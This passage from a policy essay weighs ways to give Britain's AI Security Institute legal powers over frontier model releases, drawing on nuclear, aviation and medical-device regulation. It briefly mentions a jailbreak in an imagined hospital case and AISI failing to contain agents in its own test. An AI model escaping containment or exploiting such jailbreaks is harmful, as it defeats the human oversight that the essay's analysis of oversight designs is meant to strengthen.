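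- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these principles is binding. Burnham described them as "the start of a conversation", according to the transcript Byrne published. Companies can decline both the transparency he asked for and the testing he offered.

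He hopes that the G20 will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The G20 cannot make law, and its declarations are political promises. Byrne's committee is instead taking evidence on a convention, which would bind the states that ratified it. Even then, Parliament would have to pass an Act before a British court could enforce the convention's terms against a company.

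The principles overlap with the committee's proposals on incident reporting and independent verification. They leave out liability and whistleblowers, and don't specify who would intervene when an AI system went wrong. If only the developer could intervene, its board would still make the decision in the imaginary case.

The announcement included one piece of legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has yet to pass. The Prime Minister's Office says the bill will require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and will bring data centres and managed IT providers under the rules. It does not yet cover government services, though ministers have promised a review. The bill would help a hospital's suppliers prepare for an attack, but its main duties fall on potential targets rather than on the developers of AI models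 that criminals use.

### A right of access for AISI

The smallest change would be to let AISI issue notices like the Information Commissioner's information notices. AISI could then demand an unreleased model, the developer's test records and answers to written questions, and ask a court to enforce the demand.

An Act could also set standards for that access. It could guarantee AISI a minimum testing time and a version of the model without safeguards, and let it ask for more when a model is much more capable than earlier ones.

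Legal powers would close the accountability gap when a company within reach of British law refuses to explain itself. They would matter most for reluctant developers, because AISI already does a great deal by agreement. By June 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to Lloyd's speech in Parallel Parliament. Lloyd also said that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards in response to AISI's findings.

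The company would still decide whether to release a model, and AISI could not impose any consequence for a bad explanation. A right of access would also require AISI to make new decisions that someone would have to check. A developer that thought a demand excessive would need a tribunal to appeal to, and AISI would need published rules on what it may keep, share and publish.

### AISI as the regulator

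Parliament could go further and let AISI forbid a release. The people who found the hospital jailbreak could then stop the launch until they had tested the repair. No other design would put technical knowledge and legal power so close together or allow faster action in the week before a launch.

Giving AISI legal powers would close the gap around the board's decision, but it would make AISI the judge of its own tests. A company could appeal to a tribunal, but the tribunal's members would probably know less about frontier models than the company or AISI. AISI would also set containment rules for developers even though it failed to contain agents in its own test in July 2026, so it would need an outside inspector.

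AISI's position in government is a further difficulty, as the history of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) shows. A 1954 Act made the AEC responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and keeping it safe. Its engineers knew more about reactors than anyone else, which was the main argument for combining the two roles.

The combination damaged trust in the AEC's judgement. In the early 1970s, small-scale tests in Idaho raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. The AEC issued interim rules and then held long public hearings on them, at which some of its own experts disclosed doubts about the official position. Critics concluded that an agency committed to building reactors could not judge them fairly. This mattered even without proof that any particular licence was corrupt, because the public could not tell whether the AEC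 had approved a reactor because it was safe or because approval was convenient.

In October 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. Two agencies replaced it in January 1975. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed reactors, and a separate agency developed energy technology and nuclear weapons. Safety was one reason for the change. After the oil crisis of 1973, the administration also wanted an agency that could concentrate on new sources of energy.

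The split did not change attitudes at once, since many of the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

AISI's place beside the AI Taskforce, which promotes the use of AI, creates a similar conflict. While AISI only gives advice, this conflict can at most soften that advice. If AISI could also permit or forbid releases, ministers who wanted investment from a developer would have a reason to pressure AISI over that developer's releases. AISI would therefore have to move out of the centre of government before it became the regulator.

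### A separate regulator with AISI as its adviser

The alternative is to leave AISI as a research body and give the powers to a separate regulator. AISI would test the model and report its findings to the regulator. The regulator would question the developer, decide whether the release could go ahead and defend that decision before a tribunal. The human rights committee's proposed oversight body could do this job, although its remit would be much wider than frontier models.

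This design closes the same gap around the board's decision, and AISI would no longer enforce the results of its own tests. But a finding can get lost between the two bodies, or the regulator can ignore it.

The AEC had this problem too. In 1956 its committee of outside reactor experts advised that there was not enough evidence to be confident that a fast reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway and withheld the committee's report. In 1957 Congress established the committee in law and required it to review every application for a power reactor and report in public. The AEC could still reject the committee's advice, but the public could now see when it did. Part of the Detroit reactor's core melted in 1966, without harming the public.

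A British Act could copy the 1957 arrangement. AISI would have to report on each frontier model above a certain capability level. The regulator would have to publish that report alongside its own decision, leaving out the details of any working attack.

The regulator would also need staff who could understand AISI's advice. When Congress created the NRC, it gave the new agency its own research office for this reason. Britain would then have two public bodies competing for the same few specialists, and AI companies would outbid both. The Tony Blair Institute's contributors accepted that frontier AI might eventually need a new regulator, but some wanted to wait until safety standards had matured. Giving a minister interim powers would be a quicker compromise, but the same minister might also be responsible for attracting AI companies to Britain.

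### Licensed private verifiers

A fourth design relies on private firms as independent verifiers. A developer would have to obtain a report from one of them before release, and a public body would license the firms and withdraw the licences of careless ones.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a voluntary version. AISI would help define what a competent evaluation involves, and the UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies testing laboratories in other fields, would certify the firms that met the definition. Government departments and operators of critical infrastructure would be the first customers. Britain has a head start, because its AI assurance industry already supports about 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, which gives ministers an economic reason to support the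 proposal.

Licensed verifiers would close the gap in checking companies' safety claims and could examine far more models than AISI can. A legal right of access would also put them in a stronger position than METR, which a developer can ask to leave.

But a verifier that depends on developers for its fees has a reason to be lenient. Europe's medical device rules show how this can go wrong. A French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a private German firm, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice later held that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the products unless it had evidence that something was wrong.

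British financial regulation offers a partial remedy. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to pay for a report by an outside expert, and can choose the expert. An AI regulator could do the same, so that verifiers would depend on the regulator for future work. Somebody with legal powers would still have to act on a report that found problems, so private verifiers can only supplement a regulator.

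| Design | Gap it closes | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| AISI with a right of access | A developer can refuse to explain itself | The board still decides alone; nobody can stop a release |
| AISI as regulator | Nobody outside the company can stop a release | AISI judges its own tests and sits beside the promoters of AI |
| Separate regulator, advised by AISI | Nobody outside the company can stop a release | Findings may stall between the two bodies |
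| Licensed private verifiers | Nobody has to check a company's claims | Verifiers depend on fees and cannot act on a bad result |

### Advice that someone has to answer

Parliament could also strengthen AISI's advice without giving anyone the power to stop a release. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because its investigators often had to criticise that department's regulators.

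The NTSB can enter an accident site, take records and summon witnesses, but it cannot ground an aircraft, write a rule or fine an airline. When it sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the law requires a written reply within 90 days. The secretary must say whether the department will carry out the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and explain any refusal. The public can read the reply. The NTSB then tracks the recommendation until it is satisfied with the response or gives up.

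The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body that cannot order anyone to act, but a small change to a manual counts the same as a costly redesign. The NTSB may also avoid making recommendations it knows nobody will accept.

The NTSB's campaign for automatic train control shows that an expensive recommendation can go unadopted for decades. After two trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB recommended technology that would stop a train when its driver did not. Railways and regulators objected to the expense for decades. In 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress required the technology on main lines. It later extended the deadline twice, and the railways finished installing the technology in December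 2020. By the NTSB's count, the technology could have prevented more than 150 accidents that the agency had investigated since 1969, which killed about 300 people.

The duty to reply had put the refusals on record, and the record helped Congress act quickly after Chatsworth, but refusing still had few consequences. The American nuclear safety board's advice had similar limits when the Energy Department was slow to act.

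The NTSB's recommendations also usually go to a department that can make rules for the whole industry, whereas Britain has no frontier AI regulator to receive AISI's. Parliament could give developers the duty to reply instead. In the imaginary case, the board would then have had to tell AISI and the minister in writing why it was rejecting the advice to wait. A ninety-day deadline would be useless for a launch a week away, so the law would have to forbid release until the reply arrived. The reply would also have to stay confidential until the developer had fixed the weakness.

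Such a duty would close the narrowest version of the gap, because directors would have to give reasons to a public body before the harm occurred. Some boards would wait rather than sign such a letter, but a sufficiently confident or desperate board would sign it and launch.

### The case against new powers

The Tony Blair Institute opposes making AISI a regulator because companies trust AISI as a technical body. Companies might be less candid with AISI if it also regulated them. That risk is a serious objection to combining the technical and regulatory roles, but a weaker objection to creating a separate regulator.

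American law protects candour by barring anyone suing for damages from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in court. A British Act could similarly stop the regulator from using what a company voluntarily told AISI to fine it, with exceptions for deliberate concealment and immediate danger. The exception for immediate danger would need careful drafting, because AISI looks for dangers in everything it tests. Companies are not fully candid under the present system either, as Anthropic's silence in September showed.

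Another worry is that legislation would take too long. In the debate that Parallel Parliament reproduces, Harper warned against repeating the history of the Online Safety Act. The government published its plans for that Act in 2019, Parliament passed it in 2023, and the main duties on illegal content took effect in 2025. A frontier AI law that took six years would be out of date by the time it applied.

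The usual proposal is to put companies' duties in an Act and let an expert body set and update the thresholds and testing methods. Tarassenko would, if necessary, use "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers change an Act without passing another one. This would be faster, but ministers would be less accountable because MPs would have less chance to scrutinise each change.

There is no good evidence on how legal powers would affect recruitment. AISI attracts researchers despite lower pay partly because they can study unreleased models and publish what they find. Some might leave if their work became preparation for court cases, while others might stay longer if companies could no longer ignore their results. A separate regulator would leave AISI's work unchanged, but the EU's small evaluation unit suggests that a new body might grow slowly. Regulators can pay more if the industry funds them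 through fees, as it does in finance.

Critics also fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended in 2024 that the government protect the science department and AISI from capture through stronger governance and transparency, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Lord Young, a Conservative peer, told the Lords in June that more rules would favour large companies with compliance departments over small rivals. Parliament could limit the rules to the largest developers, as California has, but developers would then lobby over the threshold. They would also have more reason to influence a regulator than an adviser, because a regulator can delay a product worth billions.

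Even without legal powers, AISI could be captured by the companies, because it needs their consent for every test and so has a reason to avoid offending them. A legal right of access would remove that reason.

Ministers' chief objection to legal powers is that the main developers are foreign. Reynolds fears that they would withhold their models from a country that regulated them, and officials worry that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator, according to Constantin. There is some support for this. In 2024 Meta withheld from the European Union a model that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Britain also has unusual access to lose, since Tarassenko says that in spring 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. AISI's skill and Britain's intelligence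 ties to the United States may explain that access better than the absence of a law, but ministers cannot easily test whether they do.

On the other side, Lord Black, a newspaper executive, argued that large technology companies will not flee proportionate rules. As proof, he pointed out that Google had just promised publishers more control over their work worldwide after Britain's competition regulator imposed binding requirements on its search business. This is only one example, and Google search earns far more from British users than a restricted research model would.

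Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law. South Korea has passed one, but its penalties are too small to make it much of a test of that claim, and the European Union has the advantage of a market several times the size of Britain's. Britain would struggle to enforce a law against an American company that the White House supports. But Britain had no such law when AISI lost access in September 2026, so avoiding regulation does not guarantee access either.

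The foreign-developer problem affects the four designs differently. A ban on releasing a model is the power most likely to drive a company away or provoke its government. A duty to answer AISI's questions is a light burden on a company, and the European Union and California already require developers to produce much of the same material. Britain could start with those duties and reserve the power to stop a release for cases where other large markets have agreed to act together.

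### What the public wants

British surveys show wide support for enforceable oversight of AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, said in the debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament that the Ada Lovelace Institute had found 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. In an earlier survey by the same institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in 2025, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years before. That survey also found that 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

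These majorities are probably too large to be explained by the exact wording of the questions. But people can tell an interviewer that dangerous products should have a regulator without giving anything up. Clement-Jones also mentioned a question closer to the choice Reynolds described, about whether Britain should accept lighter rules to keep pace with other countries, and only 48% rejected the idea. There seems to be no published question about whether people would give up access to the best American models in return for a regulator.

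Few people have pressed for AISI in particular to get legal powers. A petition to Parliament started in May 2025, *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (Parallel Parliament, 2025), asked for AISI to have legal authority to test models before release and block dangerous ones. At an early count it had 15 signatures and a projected total of 84, while a petition to raise maternity pay had more than 76,000.
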